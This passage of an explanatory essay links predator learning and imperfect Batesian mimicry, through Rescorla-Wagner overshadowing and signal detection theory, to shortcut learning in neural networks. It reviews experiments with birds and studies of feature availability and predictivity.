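| Bad-tasting prey with all three cues, and harmless prey with the colour and their own pattern and shape | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |

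Salience therefore affects the final strengths only while cues are redundant, meaning that more than one set of strengths would predict every outcome correctly. Once experience rules out all but one set, salience affects only how quickly the animal reaches it. The same mathematics describes the training of a neural network with a single layer of weights, if the square of an input's size stands in for salience, but it doesn't fully explain the training of deeper networks.

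A bird may take a long time to learn that a salient cue is unreliable. If one insect in ten is a harmless mimic with the right colour and no other cue, the bird in the example has to eat about sixty insects before the learned strength of colour falls by half. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* (2021) supports this point with a simple mathematical model in which predators have to decide what to attack while they are still learning, so they may never learn to tell poor mimics from the defended species. For a bird with a short life or a varied diet, the early stages of learning, when the salient cue dominates, may matter more than the final strengths of the cues.

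### Tests with blue tits and people

Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, tested the idea on blue tits, using artificial prey whose prominent traits were colour, pattern and shape. The birds first learned to tell rewarding prey from unrewarding prey. The researchers then measured how much the birds avoided mimics that shared one trait with the unrewarding prey, compared with perfect mimics.

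The birds avoided colour mimics about as much as perfect ones, but pattern mimics and shape mimics gained nothing from their resemblance. Kazemi and colleagues also tested how well birds learned each trait separately, to check whether they could perceive and learn about pattern and shape. The birds could perceive and learn all three traits, but learned colour fastest. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this, because a cue's salience sets both how fast an animal learns it alone and how large a share of the learning it gets when other cues are present.

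The protection was more uneven than in the worked example, where a colour mimic gets 60% of the avoidance and a pattern mimic 20%. For colour to get 90%, it would have to be 18 times as salient as each other trait. A more likely explanation is that a bird has to turn a graded expectation into a decision to attack or not. If it rejects any prey with a summed strength above 0.5, a colour mimic at 0.6 is as safe as a perfect mimic, and a pattern mimic at 0.2 is no safer than ordinary food. The learning rule doesn't cover how a bird chooses, so predicting its behaviour requires a further assumption.

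In a study by Sherratt, Whissell and colleagues (2015), *Hierarchical overshadowing of stimuli and its role in mimicry evolution*, people had to tell rewarding artificial prey from unrewarding prey. *Which traits do observers use to distinguish Batesian mimics from their models?* (Taylor, Warrin and colleagues, 2016) reports that these people, like the blue tits, relied heavily on colour. People in a similar experiment did too, perhaps so heavily that it hurt their performance. Chicks in later experiments with Taylor and colleagues' printed insects also relied most on colour, followed by size.

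Researchers can design artificial prey so that every trait is equally useful to a predator, but the traits of real insects rarely are. Taylor, Warrin and colleagues ran an online game in which people saw a wasp or a hoverfly for half a second and chose whether to "eat" or "avoid" it. The players practised on ten pictures of whole insects, with feedback after each choice, and then saw ten more, most showing only some of the insect's traits, such as its silhouette, its size or the pattern on its abdomen.

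Shape was particularly useful and easy to learn. The abdominal patterns could also have helped players tell wasps from hoverflies, but the players did not use them successfully. Taylor, Warrin and colleagues suggest that natural selection has acted more strongly on colour, because hoverflies match wasps more closely in colour than in their other traits. This agrees with the arithmetic, because once harmless prey have copied the most salient cue, it no longer separates good prey from bad, and a predator has to use another cue to do better. The game could not measure salience directly, because the insects' traits were not equally informative.

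The salience of a cue depends on the animal and its task as well as on the cue itself, so colour does not always dominate. *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* describes older experiments in which quails and rats drank dyed, flavoured water and then fell ill. Afterwards, the quails avoided the colour but not the flavour, while the rats did the reverse. Pigeons trained with a light and a sound together relied mainly on the light when the task brought a reward, but on the sound when they had to avoid something.

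Rubin and Kawahara suggest that birds that hunt insects rely more on colour than on pattern or shape because pattern and shape are unreliable when prey is seen from different distances and angles. If so, the preference for colour reflects conditions in the wild, and an experiment that makes all three traits equally clear and reliable will make the birds' neglect of pattern look less sensible than it is.

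### Changing which cue is salient

The experiment with three traits compared cues that differed in many ways besides salience. A stronger test is to change the relative salience of the cues and check whether the protection of mimics also changes. Kazemi and colleagues did this in *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits* (2015), again with blue tits. The unrewarding prey had two colour traits, black and blue, while the rewarding prey had two combinations of green, brown and grey shades.

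In one treatment, the birds found black and blue about equally salient, and mimics needed both colors to survive well. In the other, blue was more salient, and mimics with only blue did well. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this pattern. Two equally salient cues each end with an associative strength of 0.5 out of 1, so a mimic with only one of them gets half the avoidance. If blue were four times as salient as black, blue would end at 0.8, and a mimic could survive well without black.

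This result also explains why overshadowing need not produce poor mimics. When several traits of a defended species are similarly salient, a mimic has to copy them all. The quality of a mimic therefore depends on how evenly a predator spreads its attention over the traits, as well as on how well the predator can see.

### How a rough resemblance can start and improve

According to a long-standing theory, Batesian mimicry begins with one large mutation that produces a rough resemblance, followed by small improvements. The large first step matters because a mutant that looks only slightly more like the defended species may be conspicuous without being protected. In the worked example, a mutant with only the right shape would get a fifth of the avoidance, while one with the right colour would get three fifths.

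Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues tested this sequence in *Learning of salient prey traits explains Batesian mimicry evolution* (2018), using wild birds and real butterfly wings. The mimic was the black swallowtail, *Papilio polyxenes asterius*, which resembles the defended pipevine swallowtail, *Battus philenor*. The hypothesis was that the mimic's ancestor looked like *Papilio machaon*, a related yellow and black butterfly, and that the first step was melanism, a darkening of the wings. Nobody can observe the first dark mutant, so they approximated it with the wings of hybrids between *P. machaon* and the black swallowtail.

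They made a prediction for each stage. Birds should readily learn to tell the darkened mutant from the ancestral form, because otherwise the mutation would bring no advantage. The difference between the mutant and the defended species should be moderately salient, so that birds could still favour better mimics. The remaining difference between today's mimic and the defended species should be only slightly salient, which would explain why improvement levelled off. The results supported all three predictions.

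The experiment shows that birds could have driven each step, but it can't establish that they did. The hybrids carry a mixture of genes from two modern butterflies, and the original mutant may have looked different. Still, the experiment explains imperfect mimicry more specifically than poor eyesight in predators does. Birds can see a difference and still seldom learn to use it because it stands out so little.

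The rule suggests that the first step also prepares the next, because as dark but edible butterflies become common, darkness becomes a less reliable sign of a bad taste and birds have more to gain from learning about other traits. Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that predators may turn to other traits once a mimic closely matches the defended species in the salient one. Whether birds do so depends on how many mimics they meet and how much a mistake harms them.

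### What the rule leaves out

Several findings from conditioning experiments don't fit the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and some of them affect how to interpret the experiments with mimics. For example, the rule predicts no overshadowing after a single trial. In the worked example, the first insect raises colour by 0.3 and pattern by 0.1 whether the bird meets the cues together or separately, since nothing has yet reduced the surprise. But Sosa and Treviño describe experiments by James and Wagner in which rats received one shock after two cues presented together, and then reacted less to either cue alone than to the pair.

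A possible explanation is *generalisation decrement*, in which an animal responds less to anything that differs from what it met in training. A single cue differs from the original pair, so the response to it drops even if the animal learned about both cues equally well. Similarly, a blue tit might attack a pattern mimic because it lacks the defended prey's colour and so looks very different overall, even if the bird had learned the pattern. Kazemi and colleagues' separate tests show that birds can learn about pattern, but not how much they learned about it when colour was also present. Measuring how quickly the same birds then learned to avoid prey by pattern alone would help to distinguish generalisation decrement from a failure to learn the pattern in the first place.

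Other experiments suggest that animals sometimes learn about an overshadowed cue without showing it. Researchers trained animals with two cues together, then repeatedly presented the more salient one without the outcome until the animals stopped responding to it. In some of these experiments, the response to the other cue then recovered, although the animals hadn't encountered that cue again. Under the rule this can't happen, because the strength of a cue changes only when the cue is present. The comparator hypothesis proposes that animals learn both associations, and that the stronger one suppresses the response to the weaker cue.

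The difference could be large for mimicry. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a bird that has learned to ignore an unreliable colour needs more bad meals before it relies on the pattern. If what it had learned about the pattern was only suppressed, the bird could start using the pattern as soon as colour stopped working. None of the mimicry experiments described here distinguished between these two possibilities.

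The rule also treats a cue's salience as fixed, whereas Sosa and Treviño divide salience into an unacquired part, which depends on properties such as brightness and contrast, and an acquired part, which depends on experience. Cues that reliably precede something important attract more attention, as if they had become physically more intense, and cues that predict nothing lose attention. In one study they cite, a cue that had been overshadowed was later harder to learn about than a comparable cue that had not. A bird that has neglected pattern for a season may therefore be slower to learn to use it than the pattern's original salience would suggest.

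Experience can even reverse the ranking of cues. Suppose a bird learns about a pattern on drab insects until the pattern's strength reaches 1, and then meets brightly coloured insects with the same pattern. The pattern already predicts the bad taste, so under the rule the bird learns nothing about the colour. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*. Blocking is less dependable than textbooks once suggested. Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments with rats and mice. Soto replied that differences in salience between tones and lights, among other things, could explain most of the failures. Both sides agree that salience probably affects how strong blocking is.

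The rule also predicts that two equally salient cues will each reduce learning about the other, but Sosa and Treviño cite evidence that this happens with cues of low initial salience and not with highly salient ones. In the zebrafish experiment, fish trained with a light and a magnetic field together responded more to the light alone than to the pair when the researchers used the stronger of the two fields they tested. Under the rule, adding a cue that predicts the outcome should not weaken the response, so the field seems to have distracted the fish.

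Finally, the rule adds up cues and does not use categories such as "ant" or "wasp". Chittka and Osorio suggest that a partial mimic may be fully protected even if predators can tell it from the defended species. This would happen if a bird sorted prey into a few broad kinds and avoided everything it classed as a wasp as strongly as a real wasp. But a bird that summed the strengths of the cues and avoided any prey above a cut-off would behave the same way, so the success of colour mimics with blue tits is not evidence that the birds formed categories.

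*Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy* came closer to testing category learning, because its great tits had to learn about many species at once. They found bitter food under photographs of eight ant species and good food under photographs of eight ordinary spiders. One group saw only black ants, while the other saw both black ants and black-and-red ants. Both groups needed about 12 daily sessions to learn the task. The researchers then showed the birds eight species of spider that mimic ants, and expected those trained on more varied ants to avoid a wider range of mimics.

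Overall, the two groups avoided similar numbers of mimics. They differed clearly on only one species, *Micaria sociabilis*, a reddish spider that people rate as a poor mimic. Most birds that knew only black ants attacked it, while those that had learned about red and black ants tended to avoid it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain that difference by treating red as one more cue that had come before a bitter taste. The birds did not show a broader avoidance of unfamiliar ant-like spiders, which would have been better evidence that they had learned a category of "ant".

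## How neural networks come to rely on shortcut features

Neural networks can neglect one of two equally useful cues, much as birds do. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, in which two of the three properties always predicted the label. When colour and shape predicted the label, the networks represented colour much more strongly than shape. When shape and texture did, the networks represented shape more strongly. In some layers, the neglected property was even harder to decode from the network than before training.

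These preferences were predictable from the untrained networks. When the weights were still random, colour was the easiest property to decode from a network's internal activity, followed by shape and then texture. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. A property that the network already represents clearly allows large early reductions in error, and once it predicts most labels, little error is left to drive learning about anything else. Hermann and Lampinen also found that an easy feature sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

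The blue tits and the image classifiers both favoured colour, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause. Colour was easy for these networks because of how they process pixels, which has no known connection with how a blue tit sees.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it, regardless of how predictive it is. Hermann and colleagues introduced both terms in a 2023 paper and built artificial data in which they could set each separately.

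Every example in these data has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut feature and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Each number tends to have the same sign as the label, with some random variation. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that the signs match:

*ρ* = Pr(sign(*z*) = *y*)

A useless feature has a predictivity of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The input is a list of 100 numbers into which the researchers have mixed the two hidden numbers, so the network never receives either one directly.

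They changed availability in two ways before mixing the features. *Amplification* multiplies a feature by a constant, much as a larger or repeated marking makes a cue more prominent. *Nesting* passes the feature through the layers of a random network, so the trained network must undo more steps to recover it.

After training, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on 900 examples that covered the combinations of the two features evenly. For each feature, they measured how far the network's decisions agreed with those of a classifier that used that feature alone. On their scale, agreement *A* is 1 if the decisions always match and 0 if they match half the time. The network's reliance on the shortcut is the difference between the two agreements, and its *shortcut bias* compares that reliance with the ideal:

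reliance = |*A*ₛ| − |*A*꜀|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Suppose a network's decisions match the shortcut on 90% of the test examples and the core feature on 60%. On a scale where a 50% match is 0 and a 100% match is 1, the agreements are 0.8 and 0.2, so the network's reliance on the shortcut is the difference, 0.6. Its bias is this reliance minus that of an optimal classifier, because even an optimal classifier should give some weight to a shortcut that carries extra information. When the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, with the correlation that the researchers chose, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the training data justify.

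In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut was at most equally predictive and was amplified up to 64 times as much. When the two were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one network illustrated in the paper had a bias of 0.53. Nesting had a similar effect, in that networks favoured the feature that took fewer steps to recover when amplification was equal.

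The bias also depended on the network's design. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64 times, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. It stayed small in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs however many layers they have. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias. The common *ReLU* unit, for example, is nonlinear because it turns every negative value into zero.

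Hermann and colleagues then turned the same hidden numbers into pictures. Each picture contained a circle, whose colour gave the value of the shortcut feature, and a square, whose colour gave the value of the core feature. ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, relied more on the circle as its area grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle than on the square, even though the circle was less predictive.

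This may help explain why image networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. The researchers tested this with composite pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background disagreed fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have.

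This result alone shows only that the network used the background too much, not that the background was more available. Calling the background "available" because the network overused it would explain nothing. The researchers therefore changed the pictures. Accuracy on the mismatched ones rose when they enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour.

### The kernel account

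To find out why a nonlinear layer makes such a difference, Hermann and colleagues used the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn.

The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are to a network by how much a small correction to the network's answer on one changes its answer on the other. In an extremely wide network, these similarities hardly change during training. Training then amounts to spreading each known label to similar inputs, and the outcome depends on which inputs the network treats as similar before training.

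The kernel breaks down into *eigenfunctions*, the basic patterns from which the network builds its answers. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue*, *λ*, which sets how fast the network learns it. After training for a time *t* at a learning rate *η*, a fraction e^(−*ηλt*) of the error along a pattern remains. The network therefore learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue to the same accuracy in a tenth of the time.

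For the data with two features, a linear network has only one pattern that matters, a weighted sum of the features. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has a second, curved pattern, which depends on the angle between an input and the average example. Hermann and colleagues then calculated how the network's answers would respond to a slight change in the availability of each feature. The linear network always responds equally to both. The ReLU network responds more to the shortcut whenever

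*a*ₛ*μ*ₛ > *a*꜀*μ*꜀

Here *a* is a feature's amplification, and *μ* is its average distance from zero, which increases with predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network always relies more on the more amplified one. It can also rely more on a less predictive shortcut if the shortcut is amplified enough. For example, predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut correspond to *μ* values of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut needs only 1.24 times the core feature's amplification. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.6 would need about five times.

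The inequality gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The derivation also assumes an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler curve, and treats the examples of each class as tightly clustered around their average. The last assumption doesn't fit the paper's experiments, in which the spread of a feature within a class was nearly as large as its average distance from zero.

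Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to that assumption and consider data that fall into groups of unequal size. In a standard set of bird pictures, for example, 95% of the water birds appear in front of water and the rest on land. In a linear network, patterns that correspond to large groups have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

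The large groups also keep more influence after training has finished, provided that the examples within each group vary. In the simplest case, the final weight of a group's pattern is

*w* = *πm* / (*V* + *πm*²)

where *π* is the group's share of the examples, *m* is the distance of its average from zero and *V* is the average variance within groups. Take two groups with 90% and 10% of the examples, and let *m* be 1 for both. If *V* is 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If *V* is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, and the imbalance almost disappears. An analysis that assumes tight clusters will therefore miss this cause of shortcut learning.

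This is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because the two papers measure different things. Hermann and colleagues measure bias as a network's reliance on a feature minus that of an ideal classifier, which in their experiments is a linear one fitted to the same data. A linear network that minimises its squared error ends up close to that classifier, so its measured bias is close to zero. Even with this low bias, it can misclassify a water bird on land, because the background helped predict the label in the training data.

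Lim and colleagues also show that the push for a wide margin, which some researchers had mainly blamed for shortcut learning, can't be the only cause. This push arises because the usual training objective for classifiers keeps rewarding a network for greater confidence in answers that are already right. A common remedy penalises confident outputs. But as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights in a linear network approach those from training on squared error, which still favour the shortcut.

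To apply the theory to real photographs, the researchers measured the availability of a set of labels by how closely it matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In a ResNet-18 trained on bird pictures and on celebrity portraits, shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. However, the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so they have not yet shown that the measure can identify an unknown shortcut in advance. The measure may also be inaccurate for a fully trained network, because moving a group's average further from zero speeds up learning but lowers the pattern's final weight.

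A deeper limitation of the kernel account is that it treats the network's internal features as fixed, whereas ordinary networks change theirs as they learn. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained a network on coloured handwritten digits and found that it learned the colour quickly, while the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the pictures strengthened the shortcut bias, while training on smaller batches of examples, which makes each adjustment of the weights more erratic, weakened it. Their theory attributes the later change to competition between the parts of the network that detect the shortcut and the core feature, but it assumes from the start that these separate parts exist.

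### More data and longer training

If a network can stop relying on a shortcut, the amount of data should affect when it does. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule and corrections for the labels that the rule predicts badly. The length of the rule is fixed, while the corrections get longer with every example.

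Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits of correction per example, and a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The colour rule gives the shorter total description for fewer than 2,500 examples. Above that number, the shape rule does, because it saves more bits on corrections than its longer description adds. So a shortcut is a reasonable choice when data are scarce, even if it will fail later.

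Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by estimating the cost of each rule and then training networks on data sets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although real networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other. More data did not always help, because when the pictures also contained complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digits did, networks relied on the digits at intermediate sizes but on the watermarks once there were enough examples to learn them.

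Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, adopts the terms predictivity and availability and tests these properties on a feature designed to be hard to learn. The feature is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in about half of the positions is odd. The network has to discover which positions count. Longer strings make the feature less available, and scrambling it in some examples makes it less predictive.

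In one experiment, each input contained two such features. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity that ranged from useless to perfect. Paren tested a plain layered network, like most of those in the 2023 experiments, and a small transformer, the design behind current language models. With at least 80,000 training examples, both networks learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. This result qualifies the conclusion that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, since the 2023 experiments with numerical inputs used only 3,200 training examples.

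The result also depends on how hard the core feature is. Paren combined five easy features, each 60% predictive, with one perfect feature. After training on 8,000 examples, both networks generally failed to use the perfect feature if it had 10 bits or more. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the plain network but often made the transformer worse.

Across the experiments, the transformer handled unreliable features better than the plain network did, but handled complicated features worse. The transformer also had about 35 times as many adjustable weights and was trained with different settings, so the difference may not be due to its design alone. On a single 18-bit feature with 80,000 examples, the transformer did no better than guessing after 10,000 training steps but was perfect after 100,000, so a network that does not use a core feature may not have trained for long enough.

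Noise in the inputs can also keep a network from learning the rule that generated the labels. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that when some input bits are wrong, a simpler rule often predicts the labels best, and that transformers converged on this simpler rule.

The tendency to learn strong features first depends partly on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised form of Muon, a newer method for adjusting weights. In simple linear networks that start from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, and the time before each is learned is inversely proportional to its strength. The idealised Muon learns them all together. But Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the noise from small batches, which are normal in practice, brings back one-at-a-time learning.

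### Overshadowing as a linear special case

The resemblance between overshadowing and shortcut learning has a mathematical basis. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the least-mean-squares rule, also called the delta rule, for training a single linear unit. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the Rescorla-Wagner rule as a version of the delta rule with extra parameters, including salience. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) calls the two rules "effectively identical" because both compare the outcome with the summed prediction of all the cues present.

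A few lines of algebra connect salience with amplification. A linear unit multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. After each example, the delta rule changes the weight by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *η* × (*λ* − output) × *x*ᵢ

where *λ* is now the correct answer, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and no longer an eigenvalue. Suppose a cue has size *a*ᵢ whenever it is present. Its contribution to the prediction, *V*ᵢ, is *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, so this contribution changes by

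Δ*V*ᵢ = *η* × *a*ᵢ² × (*λ* − Σ*V*)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with *a*ᵢ² in place of salience. A cue twice as large is four times as salient, and the 64-fold amplification in the 2023 experiments corresponds to a salience ratio of 4,096. Researchers who simulate conditioning sometimes also use the size of an input to represent salience. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) represents a more salient cue by multiplying its input by 1.2.

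But amplification is only one source of availability, and the algebra doesn't represent nesting. A single linear unit can't undo the layers that hide a nested feature, so it would learn little about the feature, however salient the feature is. Hoppe and colleagues also object that salience is often ill-defined, and that adding it to the rule to explain overshadowing risks circular reasoning. Availability carries the same risk unless researchers set it in advance or measure it independently of what the trained network uses, for instance by decoding features before training.

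When two cues are redundant, the linear unit therefore reproduces overshadowing, and a cue amplified 64 times as much as the other would get more than 99.9% of the learning. Nonlinear networks also favour the more available of two equally predictive features, but salience alone no longer determines each feature's share of the learning.

The two kinds of learner respond differently to conflicting examples. These examples remove the effect of salience on what a linear unit finally learns, as the harmless prey did in the earlier worked example, because a smaller weight compensates exactly for a larger cue. A linear network would remain biased only if its training stopped early.

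A nonlinear network can stay biased towards a shortcut even when the shortcut and the core feature disagree on some examples. In the 2023 experiments, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 disagreed with the core feature on roughly 15% of examples, and the networks still relied on it too heavily. In the kernel account, this happens because of how nonlinear units shape similarity. Another possibility, which Paren mentions, is that a network relies on the shortcut and memorises the examples where it fails. The shortcut and its memorised exceptions then fit the training data as well as the core feature does, which in effect makes the two features redundant again.

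The Rescorla-Wagner rule therefore describes networks well early in training, and in tasks where the shortcut never fails. But it overestimates how much counterexamples will reduce reliance on the shortcut. A few counterexamples are enough for a linear learner if training lasts long enough, but for a nonlinear network they may also need to be so numerous or varied that memorising them is harder than learning the core feature.

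Birds are not simple linear learners either, so this failure of the rule doesn't mean that birds and networks differ. The experiments with blue tits and artificial prey mainly tested redundant cues, for which linear and nonlinear learners behave alike. For a closer comparison, researchers could make a salient colour slightly less reliable than a pattern and train birds until their choices stopped changing. Birds that still relied mainly on colour would resemble the nonlinear networks.

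A neglected feature may also leave a trace in a network. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with both halves predicting the label perfectly. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the researchers replaced the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to this task and finds that the strongest components of the trained networks do respond to the photographs. This loosely resembles the proposal that animals learn about an overshadowed cue without showing it, though no source here draws that parallel. If the parallel holds, some networks may need less new training to use a neglected feature than their answers suggest.

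## When relying on a rough cue pays

Taylor and colleagues found that great tits can learn to tell a wasp from even a close mimic. Yet birds also avoid hoverflies that look only roughly like wasps. Overshadowing may be one reason, since a bird may have learned little about the traits that differ. Or the bird may notice the difference but do better to ignore it, because a sting harms it more than a missed meal.

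### The break-even chance

Signal detection theory describes how an observer should choose between two actions when its evidence is uncertain. Engineers and mathematicians developed it in the 1950s while studying signals in noisy communication channels. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the theory's central rule, which applies easily to a bird facing a wasp-like insect.

Suppose the bird gains a benefit *b* from eating a harmless insect, pays a cost *c* for attacking a wasp, and gains or loses nothing by leaving the insect alone. If *p* is the chance that the insect is harmless, an attack brings *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. The bird should therefore attack only if

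*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a bird gains 1 unit from eating a harmless insect and loses 4 from attacking a wasp, attacking wasp-like insects is worthwhile only when more than 80% of them are harmless. If half are harmless, the bird should avoid them all.

Suppose that 60% of the mimics have a visible flaw, such as short antennae, and that 20% of the wasps have it too. Among 50 mimics and 50 wasps, 30 mimics and 10 wasps have the flaw. An insect with the flaw therefore has a 0.75 chance of being harmless, which is still below the 0.8 at which attacking breaks even. If the bird attacked all 40 of these insects, it would gain 30 and lose 40, so it should avoid them even if it sees the flaw perfectly.

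The answer changes when mimics become more common:

| Mimics per wasp | Chance that an insect with the flaw is harmless | Chance that an insect without it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 (avoid) | 0.33 (avoid) |
| 2 | 0.86 (attack) | 0.50 (avoid) |
| 10 | 0.97 (attack) | 0.83 (attack) |

The flaw affects what the bird should do only when there are between 1⅓ and 8 mimics per wasp. Below that range the bird should avoid every insect, and above it the bird should attack every one. If the penalty for a sting were 2 instead of 4, the lower end of the range would fall to ⅔, and the bird should attack insects with the flaw even when mimics and wasps are equally common.

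This argument holds only if the mimic's flaw is an imperfect guide. If no wasp ever had short antennae, and the bird could be sure of what it saw, short antennae would justify an attack however painful the sting. If a bird ignores a perfectly reliable difference, there must be another explanation, such as too little time to look or too little experience to know what the difference means.

The theory also covers cues that vary continuously. It combines all the evidence into one number, here how wasp-like the insect looks, and the values for mimics and wasps form overlapping bell curves. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d*′ ("d prime"), which measures how well the observer can tell mimics from wasps. The point on the scale where the observer switches from attacking to avoiding measures its *bias*.

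Suppose a bird meets equal numbers of mimics and wasps, with a *d*′ of 2. If a sting does as much harm as a meal does good, the best switching point is halfway between the two averages, and the bird attacks 84% of mimics and 16% of wasps. If a sting does four times as much harm, the best point shifts, and the bird, with the same eyesight, attacks 62% of mimics and under 5% of wasps.

*The evolution of imperfect mimicry* (Sherratt, 2002) used a model of this kind to explain why mimics stop improving. Past a certain point, a closer resemblance brings little or no advantage if the species being copied is very harmful to attack, or if the mimic is rare or makes a poor meal. A vague likeness to an extremely noxious species usually protects a mimic well, but a mimic of a mildly noxious species needs a much closer likeness. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig,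 2013) compared 11 explanations for poor mimicry and found the most support for this one, although biologists had studied few species thoroughly enough to weigh all 11.

### How common the mimics are

Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, points to three experiments in which birds attacked more defended artificial prey when such prey were common than when they were rare. These results contradict older theories, which assumed that a predator needs a roughly fixed number of bad meals to learn to avoid a defended prey.

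Signal detection theory offers an explanation. As defended prey become more common, the bird should become more cautious and so be less likely to attack each one, but there are also more of them to attack by mistake. In Lynn's calculation, the total number of attacks therefore rises as defended prey go from rare to moderately common, then falls as they become very common. Lynn also uses the theory, unusually, to represent inexperience instead of poor perception. A young bird may see clearly that two insects differ and still be unsure which one to eat.

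*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) compared two forests with very different proportions of mimics. The butterfly *Adelpha iphiclus* is probably distasteful, since its caterpillars eat plants that may be toxic. Its presumed mimic, *Adelpha serpa*, looks almost identical except for slightly different white bands. At each site the researchers set out 500 paper replicas of each species, and 500 of an edible butterfly for comparison, then counted those with beak marks in their plasticine bodies.

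| | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Live butterflies recorded: model species | 36 | 84 |
| Live butterflies recorded: mimic | 22 | 1 |
| Attacks on replicas of the model species | 30 | 10 |
| Attacks on replicas of the mimic | 56 | 9 |
| Attacks on replicas of the edible butterfly | 52 | 17 |

Birds in Costa Rica attacked the mimic about as often as the edible butterfly, so they evidently saw the difference between the mimic and the model species. In Ecuador, where mimics were rare, birds attacked the mimic no more often than the model. The white bands of the mimic and model differed more in Ecuador than in Costa Rica, so a closer resemblance can't explain this result.

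With only two sites, however, something other than frequency could explain the difference. Birds in Ecuador attacked fewer replicas of every kind, perhaps because there were fewer birds or more alternative food. A split of 10 attacks to 9 is also too small a sample to rule out a moderate preference, and no one has measured the toxins in the adult butterflies.

The Costa Rican result is surprising because mimics made up only 38% of the two species there, whereas in an older experiment with caged starlings they still had some protection at 60%. The threshold rule allows for both results, because the tipping point depends on the payoffs and on how informative the flaw is. With the payoffs in the worked example, a bird facing 38% mimics should attack prey with the flaw if the flaw is at least 6.5 times as common in mimics as in the model species. The birds may also have been responding to the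 mixture of prey that season. Between January and March 2016, just before the experiment and during its first weeks, the researchers recorded 12 mimics and only one member of the model species. However, some predators remember a bad meal for more than a year.

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, object that the standard rule treats each decision in isolation. They modelled an animal that must build up energy reserves before it can breed. Whenever it notices a possible predator, it must either flee or keep feeding. The standard rule implies that it should flee more readily where predators are common. In their model it should often flee less readily, because fleeing uses up energy and the danger will be just as great when it next tries to feed. If the danger is likely to pass soon, it makes sense again to flee and wait.

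Holen and Sherratt (2020) reviewed other models with repeated encounters and found a limit to such reversals. In those models, more undesirable encounters make an observer more accepting only if the encounters are merely worse than the alternatives, not harmful in themselves. A sting is harmful in itself, so the conclusion about wasps still holds. It could reverse for a model species that is merely hard to catch, since a bird surrounded by such insects has little better to chase. The worked example also assumes that a bird loses nothing by leaving an insect, which is untrue if the bird is starving.

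### Quick decisions and broad categories

The threshold rule treats the bird's evidence as fixed, but a bird can often get more by looking longer. Chittka and Osorio argue that a predator may not have time for this. Under noisy conditions, an observer gathers evidence until it has enough to decide, so hard distinctions take longer than easy ones. Bees, mice and people all discriminate better when they have more time.

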